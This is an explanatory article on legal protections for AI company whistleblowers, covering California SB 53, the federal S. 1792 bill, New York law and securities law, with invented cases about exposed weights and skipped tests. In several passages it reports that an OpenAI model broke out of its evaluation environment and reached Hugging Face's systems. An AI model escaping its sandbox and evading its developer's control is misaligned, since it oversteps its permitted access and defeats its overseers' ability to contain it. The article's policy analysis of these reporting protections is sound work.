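# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees and how they relate to coordinated security disclosure

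## Insiders, outsiders and the problem of reporting danger at an AI company

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Lawmakers wrote most of them to address matters such as fraud, before the present artificial intelligence (AI) industry existed. Employees of companies that build advanced AI may learn of a dangerous system, or a hole in the company's security, well before anyone else could, and they may lose their jobs if they tell the wrong person. People outside these companies also find faults in AI products, and they have a separate way to report them, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which comes from computer security rather than employment law.

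### Frontier developers and model weights

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, defines the term by computing power. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used in later adjustments to the model. Some of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

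Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in very large files, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to run a finished model per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

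Theft of a model's weights would create safety risks as well as commercial losses. A developer trains its public models to refuse certain requests, filters their inputs and outputs, and can cut off customers who misuse the service. None of these safeguards binds someone who has the weights, and the developer cannot recall a copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry much the same risks as weights that a company publishes, except that the thief would get the most capable models and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company.

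It is hard to say how often this has happened. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a developer may have no duty to announce a theft. Under SB 53, for example, the copying of weights is not in itself an incident that a company must report to the state unless it results in death or bodily injury.

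RAND's researchers, who interviewed 32 specialists in security and AI, listed measures that frontier developers should treat as urgent. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running programmes to detect disloyal staff. Companies had not fully implemented these measures at the time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, warns that private laboratories face threats from nation states that no single company can handle alone. It proposes, among other measures, vetting personnel who have access to sensitive AI capabilities. Employees matter to the security of weights both because they might steal them and because they might be the first to notice that someone could.

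### What employees can see

AI companies usually use a model internally before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. The interval has probably shortened since then, though companies often do not publish its length, and some models may never be released.

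During that time, outsiders can examine the model only if the company lets them. Employees may be using versions without the public product's safety filters, and the models may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. If a model misbehaves in this setting, or an employee misuses it, the evidence will be in internal logs and conversations.

Outsiders also struggle to assess the company's defences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found that outsiders could not tell whether the leading developers followed several recommended practices for protecting model weights, including access controls and the detection of insider threats. It also cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they publish. The average score was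 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the companies do to reduce them.

Disclosure rules have since narrowed the gap without closing it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights and tests for catastrophic risk. The company may redact passages when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety. Readers can learn from the published framework what the company has committed to do, but few people besides engineers with access to the relevant systems can see whether it does so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on compliance with such frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audits exist.

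Thousands of outsiders are willing to probe AI systems for faults, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. That is far more people than any company employs to do this, and they are more varied and independent than a company's staff. They can readily discover what a released product does, but they are unlikely to learn that a manager postponed a repair or that nobody ran a test.

### Whistleblowing and vulnerability disclosure

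A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Retaliation is harm the employer does to the worker because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. In an industry that pays staff partly in shares, it can also include interfering with shares the worker has already earned.

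A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. The person reporting, the subject and the recipient must all qualify. An employee who is right about a serious danger may still be unprotected if the statute covers only certain staff, only breaches of law, or only reports to certain officials. Bommasani and colleagues treat these limits as legislative choices that involve tradeoffs. Extending protection to contractors, for instance, would make companies more accountable but might require them to build additional reporting channels.

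In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the flaw. The delay gives the maker a chance to protect users before attackers learn of the problem.

Three invented cases will serve to test these rules.

In the case of the exposed weights, a security engineer at a frontier developer finds that contractors' accounts can copy the weights of an unreleased model. The engineer's managers postpone the fix until after a launch. This is a security lapse, a weakness in a developer's defences that could let someone steal its technology. As far as the engineer knows, nobody has copied anything.

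In the case of the skipped test, an employee learns that the company released a model without running a promised test for dangerous capabilities. No one has been harmed, and the model may be safe, but without the test nobody knows whether it is.

In the case of the leaking service, an outside researcher finds that the company's public AI service reveals other users' data. Security specialists would call this a vulnerability, a flaw in a product or service that an attacker can exploit. The researcher has no job at the company to lose, but also has no contract or colleagues there and cannot see what caused the leak.

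### The "Right to Warn" letter

The debate about AI whistleblowers took its present form on 4 June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signatories then employed at OpenAI withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, which tied departing employees' shares to a promise not to criticise the company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

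The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the company, which may itself be failing to deal with the problem.

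They asked the companies to commit to four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits a worker had already earned. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about its technology with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

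The last principle is the most demanding for companies, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one existed. Until then, they held that employees should remain free to go to the public. The signatories asked companies to commit to all four principles voluntarily. They did not propose a statute, although their best-known claim was that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

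That claim has held up fairly well. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues cited a survey of whistleblower protections in several jurisdictions and reported that many do centre on violations of law. In their example, which is close to the skipped test, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a more recent case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion article in favour of stronger protection. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body. The claim is too sweeping if it means that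 the law never protects warnings about dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that a federal statute has long protected reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only when government employees make them.

The letter drew criticism for its lack of detail. On the day it appeared, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in an accompanying *New York Times* article concerned Microsoft, which in the view of some staff had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. The newsletter also suggested that the signatories may have given so little detail because the agreements they were complaining about forbade them to say more. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the signatories had little to report or were unable to report it.

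OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, it also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. A company hotline meets only part of the signatories' second request, which was for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

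California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

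## Who is protected, and for reporting what

American law has no general protection for employees of private companies who report danger. What they can safely report depends on the statute and the state. California's law matters most for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, but it protects only people whose employment it governs.

### Four kinds of subject

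Like many whistleblower laws, California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of lawbreaking. It covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing "a violation of state or federal statute", or a breach of a local, state or federal regulation. Employees are still protected if their reasonable belief turns out to be wrong, but there must be a rule that the employer appears to have broken.

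New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the conduct is illegal. It covers former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court applied a similarly worded federal statute for government employees and considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. New York's courts need not follow that decision, but it suggests how the standard might apply. A report that a particular model, already on sale, gives working instructions for a nerve agent would probably qualify, while a general fear that AI will end badly probably would not. New York sets no minimum number of victims, so a significant danger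 to one person can be enough, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by the Institute for Law & AI.

SB 53 also protects reports of danger, but the danger must be much larger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

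The remaining subject of reports is security lapses, which so far appear only in a bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect employees who report "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The bill calls such a lapse an "AI security vulnerability", which is not the usual sense of "vulnerability". An employee reporting one would not have to point to a broken law or to anyone in danger.

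### Two levels of protection under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies to publish and report certain information, and adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code. Together with section 1102.5 of that code, these provisions protect employees at two levels.

Any employee of a frontier developer can report a breach of the transparency rules. Those rules are state law, so section 1102.5 already protects the report, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. However, an employee who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law is protected only if they are a covered employee, which the act defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

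It is unclear who this covers, and LawAI sets out a broad reading and a narrow one. On the broad reading, anyone responsible for information security might count, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights. That could be a large share of a company's staff. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members of it who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the broad wording favours covering most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide, so employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report.

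The security engineer in the case of the exposed weights has a better claim to protection than most employees. A company has to report a theft of weights to the state only if someone dies or is injured, but damage to or loss of property is enough when deciding which employees are covered. So the people who guard the weights can be covered because of a kind of theft that their employer need not report. This is uncertain, though, because a company whose weights have been copied still has them, and a court would have to decide whether it had lost property. Under the act, a fall in the value of its shares does not count as such a loss.

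Contractors have neither level of protection. An earlier version of the bill included them, but late amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. LawAI considers the omission particularly serious because frontier developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Some full-time contractors on long engagements might persuade a court that they are employees. But in the case of the exposed weights, a contractor who noticed that the accounts could copy the model would be in a much weaker position than the engineer.

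The journalist Winshell (2025) criticized these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is fair for contractors but too harsh for employees, who gained some protection they did not have before.

The act's whistleblower provisions also apply only to companies that have crossed the computing threshold. As of January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly done so, and only OpenAI also had enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. That count is probably out of date, given how fast companies have scaled up training, though developers seldom publish their computing totals. A worker at a company just below the threshold is protected only by section 1102.5. Once a company crosses it, the provisions cover risks from any of its foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), not just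 its largest.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition has several conditions, and a report has to meet all of them. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must stand to contribute materially to the harm. The harm must exceed the thresholds for casualties or damage, and must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

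- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not cover risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

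The word "storage" helps the engineer with the exposed weights, because it means the danger can begin with a badly guarded file. The rest of the definition helps less. If a thief used the model to plan a cyberattack and directed each step personally, the attack would have human oversight, so it would fall outside the list however much damage it did, as LawAI points out. The engineer would do better to argue that the thief could use the model to make a weapon or set it to attack computer systems on its own.

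The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over separate incidents. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. No single event would kill more than 50 people, so an employee might not be able to report the total as a catastrophic risk. The rule makes some sense in an act about sudden disasters, but it doesn't depend on how well the employee understands the danger or how many people it would kill in total.

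In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models evaded their developer's control, which is close to what SB 53's drafters had in mind when they defined catastrophic risk. Yet *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. An employee who had predicted the incident exactly would have predicted far too little damage to meet the definition's threshold. To claim protection for warning of a catastrophic risk, the employee would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to much greater harm.

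All of this is subject to the standard of "reasonable cause to believe", which LawAI regards as favourable to whistleblowers. Employees need reasonable grounds for believing that there is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the required scale. They do not have to prove that it would happen, or even that it is likely. A company's own assessments can supply reasonable grounds. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, which means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. An engineer who found the weights of such a model exposed could cite the rating. Someone working on a model that nobody had assessed would have much less evidence.

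Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel that large frontier developers must provide. But if the company identifies and punishes them, they need reasonable cause to claim protection under SB 53, so an employee who used the channel properly may still have no claim.

### When a broken promise is a breach of law

For most employees, the more useful part of SB 53 is probably its publication requirements. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers testing, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models in internal use. The company has a good deal of freedom in deciding what to promise, but it breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

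Under SB 53, an employee who reports that a company skipped a test it had promised to run is reporting a breach of law. The employee need not be a covered employee or show that anyone is in danger. Before SB 53, skipping such a test generally broke no law, which was the problem the "Right to Warn" signatories complained of in 2024. LawAI considers the increase in reportable safety issues the act's major success.

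Some of the transparency rules also apply to smaller frontier developers, which must publish a basic report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee can report a breach of any of these rules.

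The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used this part of the act in September 2026 to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is based on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which sets out "risk tiers" for four categories of danger: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in a tier from one to three for every category, with different precautions for each tier. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the accompanying safety documents gave a tier for any category.

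OpenAI said it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal document that it describes as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project replied, in effect, that this was the wrong document. The Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger just shown by the escape of OpenAI's models.

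OpenAI introduced the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements, including SB 53. If this is the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI has to comply with it, and an assessment under a different document may not be enough. The Midas Project has the stronger argument on the published facts, but its allegations are an outside group's analysis, not a court's finding.

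The dispute also shows the limits of what outsiders can do. The Midas Project could see that the tiers were missing from the published documents, but not whether OpenAI had worked them out and left them unpublished or had never made the assessments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, so either could be a breach, but the second would be worse. Employees would know which it was, and any who reasonably believed that the company had skipped the assessments could report it as a breach of law, whatever their job.

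*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act depends on this sort of information because it provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Violations can be detected only through media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, according to the paper.

When an employee reports that a company has broken its own framework, the claim depends on the framework's wording. In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for extended periods, which it believed this one could not. According to Fortune (2026),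 the company acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". Such ambiguity makes the decision to report more frightening, but a whistleblower may still be protected, because an employee can have reasonable cause to believe there was a breach even if the company's reading turns out to be correct.

A vague framework gives employees fewer possible breaches to report than a precise one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the act's minimum requirements were low, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so for some weeks an employee may be unable to tell whether the company has broken its promise or withdrawn it.

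### Whether California changed the act in 2026

On 21 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. It wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the act. The proposals did not address which workers are protected, but they would have helped whistleblowers indirectly, because an employee could have reported a failure to monitor a model as a breach of law.

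The request had little chance because it came only ten days before the legislature finished its session. No amendment to SB 53 is known to have passed in 2026. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement the act, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

Two other laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent organisations that verify companies' claims (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In time this system may reduce the reliance on tips that ARI complained of. Another, SB 947, limits the use of automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. It forbids employers to use such systems to predict that a worker will exercise legal rights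 and then act against the worker for it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Those rights presumably include making a protected disclosure, in which case an AI company could not lawfully use its own technology to identify and punish likely whistleblowers.

### The federal bill

S. 1792 would be broader than California's law in most respects. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from discrimination both during and after their work. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to a company that trains frontier models.

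A security lapse counts under the U.S. Senate bill only if the technology at risk is "emerging", which the bill defines as comparable to or better than the state of the art at the time of the lapse. The weights of an unreleased frontier model would easily qualify, but those of a model two generations old might not, even if that model could still do harm. The lapse only has to make it possible for someone to acquire the technology, so an employee could report it before any theft and without estimating what a thief might do.

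The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation". This means either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second meaning resembles New York's law, but New York protects a report that the danger exists, while the bill requires the employee to reasonably believe that the company has failed to deal with it. An employee who raised an alarm before managers had time to respond might therefore have more trouble under the bill than under New York's section 740.

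Under the bill, only breaches of federal law count as AI violations. SB 53 is a state law, so a company that ignored its published framework would not commit an AI violation for that reason alone. The bill would therefore add to California's protections without replacing them.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Three broader federal proposals for regulating frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, had not become law either, so they do not yet add to employees' legal protections.

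Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, could remove some protection. This bipartisan discussion draft would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years after enactment. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. If Congress overrode only SB 53's transparency requirements, the whistleblower protections would remain, but companies would no longer have the duties whose breach employees can now report. An employee who learned of a skipped test would be in roughly the same position as the "Right to Warn" signatories were.

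### Misleading investors

Federal securities law also protects some reports that need not concern AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other federal frauds, or a breach of any Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. It also covers employees of subsidiaries whose results appear in a publicly traded company's accounts. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act extends to employees of a publicly traded company's private contractors, a group that California left out of SB 53.

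The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people who report securities violations, and it applies to private companies, which can defraud investors when they sell shares. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who has told only a manager must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore gave its American staff Sarbanes-Oxley protection for telling a supervisor that they suspect the company is misleading investors. Before the listing, they had to report to the SEC to be protected under Dodd-Frank. Google's staff already had Sarbanes-Oxley protection because its parent company is listed.

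The listing also gives employees more to report. A listed company has to describe its business and risks to investors in a prospectus and then in regular filings. If the company says it restricts access to model weights, and an engineer knows that contractors can copy them, the engineer may have grounds for reporting a misleading statement. SB 53 has much the same effect with safety frameworks, because a published description gives employees something to compare with practice. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers reports of violations of SEC rules, including those adopted in 2023 on disclosing material cybersecurity incidents. The exposed weights would not obviously qualify as an incident, since nobody is known to have taken them.

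Securities law, however, protects investors, whose interests are not the same as the public's. A false statement generally violates it only if the statement is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that frankly warns shareholders that its models might contribute to a disaster has not deceived them about that risk, even if the warning alarms everyone else.

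### The two employees under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the engineer who finds the exposed weights and the employee who learns of the skipped test, assuming that both work for a large frontier developer, that the law in question governs their employment, and that they report to someone the law allows them to tell.

| Law | Exposed weights | Skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5, leaving SB 53 aside | Probably unprotected; few rules require a company to guard its own model | Probably unprotected; releasing an untested model is generally lawful |
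| SB 53, breach of the transparency rules (any employee) | Protected if the framework promises controls that the contractors' access contradicts | Protected if the framework promises the test, or if the company falsely claims to have run it |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk (covered employees only) | Possibly protected, if a theft could foreseeably lead to a disaster of a listed kind | Doubtful; without the test there may be little evidence of danger |
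| New York Labor Law 740 | Possibly protected; the danger must be substantial and specific | Doubtful as a danger; protected if a law required the test |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Protected only if the company appears to have misled investors about security | Protected only if it appears to have misled investors about testing |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Protected if the model is near the state of the art | Protected only if the company broke federal law or ignored a substantial and specific danger |

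S. 1792 would help the engineer most. To be protected now, the engineer has to point to a promise in the company's framework that the badly configured account breaks, or argue that the account could lead to a disaster. The bill would protect the engineer just for describing the account.

The less a company tests, the harder it is for its staff to show a specific danger, so laws that protect reports of danger work badly for the employee reporting a skipped test. SB 53's publication duties avoid this problem because the employee only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. But they help only if the company is large enough to be required to have a framework and the framework mentions the test. New York may come to offer something similar, since Ziosi reports that SB 53 has already inspired comparable frameworks there and in Illinois.

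### The argument over the threshold

One advantage of restricting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, according to LawAI, is that the reports should be better informed, because the people responsible for preventing serious incidents are likely to be the best judges of them. This matters more when the officials who receive the reports have little expertise, since they could easily miss a good warning among many confused ones. LawAI says that both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need access to specialists.

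A high threshold may also reduce leaks. Every report gives another person confidential information, and a detailed account of how to steal a model could help a thief. The California Legislature recognised this risk when it exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law, saying their contents could threaten public safety.

Critics think the drafters narrowed the protections far too much. An article in Tech Policy Press called the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and objected that the incidents it refers to set an unprecedented and high bar. LawAI mainly objects that AI risks are new and hard to quantify, so an employee who cannot tell whether a danger might kill 30 people or 300 may keep quiet. Read literally, the act does not protect an employee who reports a risk of 49 deaths to the government unless the company has also broken a law. LawAI adds that the act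 does not protect warnings about the risk of a critical safety incident as such, even inside the company, so an employee may have to wait until after an incident that the warning could have prevented.

The critics have the stronger case on the casualty threshold. Well-informed people make better reports, which is a reason to limit who can report or to require reasonable grounds, and SB 53 does both. But it does not justify excluding a danger to 40 people that an expert fully understands. Fear of leaks does not justify the threshold either, because a report about 40 possible deaths need not contain more secrets than one about 60, and the act already protects only reports made to officials and certain people within the company.

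Limiting reports to covered employees is easier to defend, but it assumes that the people a company makes responsible for risk are the ones who will notice it. An engineer who maintains the computing systems, or a manager who sees a launch schedule change, may come across a danger the safety team has missed.

How much the threshold deters people from reporting is still unknown. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports by covered employees, but it will not include people who read the definition and decided not to report.

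## Whom an employee may tell

An employee whose job and concern both qualify for legal protection can still lose it by telling the wrong person. The engineer who finds the exposed weights could go back to a manager, use an anonymous company channel, write to a government office or call a journalist. That choice would affect both the engineer's legal position and the chance of anyone closing the contractors' accounts.

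### A manager

Most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the company first, and most of the laws that might cover them protect this. Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an employee can report a breach of law to "a person with authority over the employee" or to a colleague who has authority to investigate, discover or correct it. This applies whether or not reporting the problem is part of the employee's job, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. That matters to security engineers because their job includes reporting weaknesses, and an employer might otherwise argue that a report was just routine work.

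SB 53 has a similar rule for covered employees, the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic risk to anyone with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to deal with it. LawAI sees an advantage in this because it steers employees towards the colleagues best able to judge the risk. Under either law, the person told must have some authority, so an engineer who mentions the exposed weights to a teammate or posts about them in a general chat channel has probably not made a protected disclosure.

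A manager, unlike a regulator, can revoke the contractors' access that afternoon. But in this case the managers already know about the problem and have decided to wait until after the launch. Telling them again might strengthen the engineer's legal claim, but it would not protect the weights.

### The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report concerns without going through their managers. Under the Labor Code section published by FindLaw, this must be a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act's transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

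The quarterly rule is probably the most valuable part, because a manager who postpones a repair can no longer assume the board won't hear about it. However, three months is a long time to leave model weights exposed, and the act does not require directors to do anything once they know.

To send the monthly updates, the company must be able to write to someone it cannot identify. Companies usually do this through a web portal where the employee logs in to read and answer messages. OpenAI, which calls its portal the Integrity Line, says it has no access to the metadata that would identify an anonymous user.

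Technical anonymity may not help much if only a few people could have written the report. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote it, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. It also notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the author. The engineer with the exposed weights has already complained to managers, so they would be the obvious suspect.

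An employee whom the company identifies may then be unprotected, because SB 53 requires only good faith to use the channel but requires reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. Good faith means honesty, while reasonable cause also depends on the evidence. Suppose an employee hears a rumour that a model has helped testers to design a pathogen, sincerely believes it, and reports it without having seen any results. If the company dismisses the employee for the report, a court might find that the rumour did not amount to reasonable cause, even though the employee used the channel as the legislature intended.

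Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig has argued that a good-faith standard would be simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. He seems right at least about internal reports. Requiring some evidence may be reasonable before an employee gives confidential material to an outsider, but when a mistaken report stays inside the company, the company loses little more than the time spent checking it.

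SB 53 also does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company could apparently put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. A company does not have to open the channel to employees who are not covered employees, so it is unclear whether they will get access. LawAI thinks that section 1102.5 would protect them if they used the channel to report a breach of law, because the people who run it have authority to investigate.

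SB 53's channel also stops at the board, which is less than the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted.

### What the companies' own policies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires, and OpenAI has published the fullest set of promises. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and the "extended workforce", which includes the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. It lets them report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first.

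OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. A report of misconduct goes to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30. A safety concern receives a review, which the policy says is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff consult experts and ask whether the right people have made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to a safety committee of the board. They can also conclude that it is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling.

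This is a sensible way to handle experts' disagreements about a model's risks, but it is much less useful to the engineer with the exposed weights. If the right executives knew about the contractors' access and chose to launch first, a reviewer could find that the process had worked even though the weights were still exposed.

The difference between the two procedures also affects an employee who learns of a skipped test. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it lists violations of AI law, and intentional violations of its own AI safety policies, as misconduct. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its published framework. The employee would do well to describe the skipped test as a breach of that law, because the policy mentions its targets of two and 30 days only for misconduct reports.

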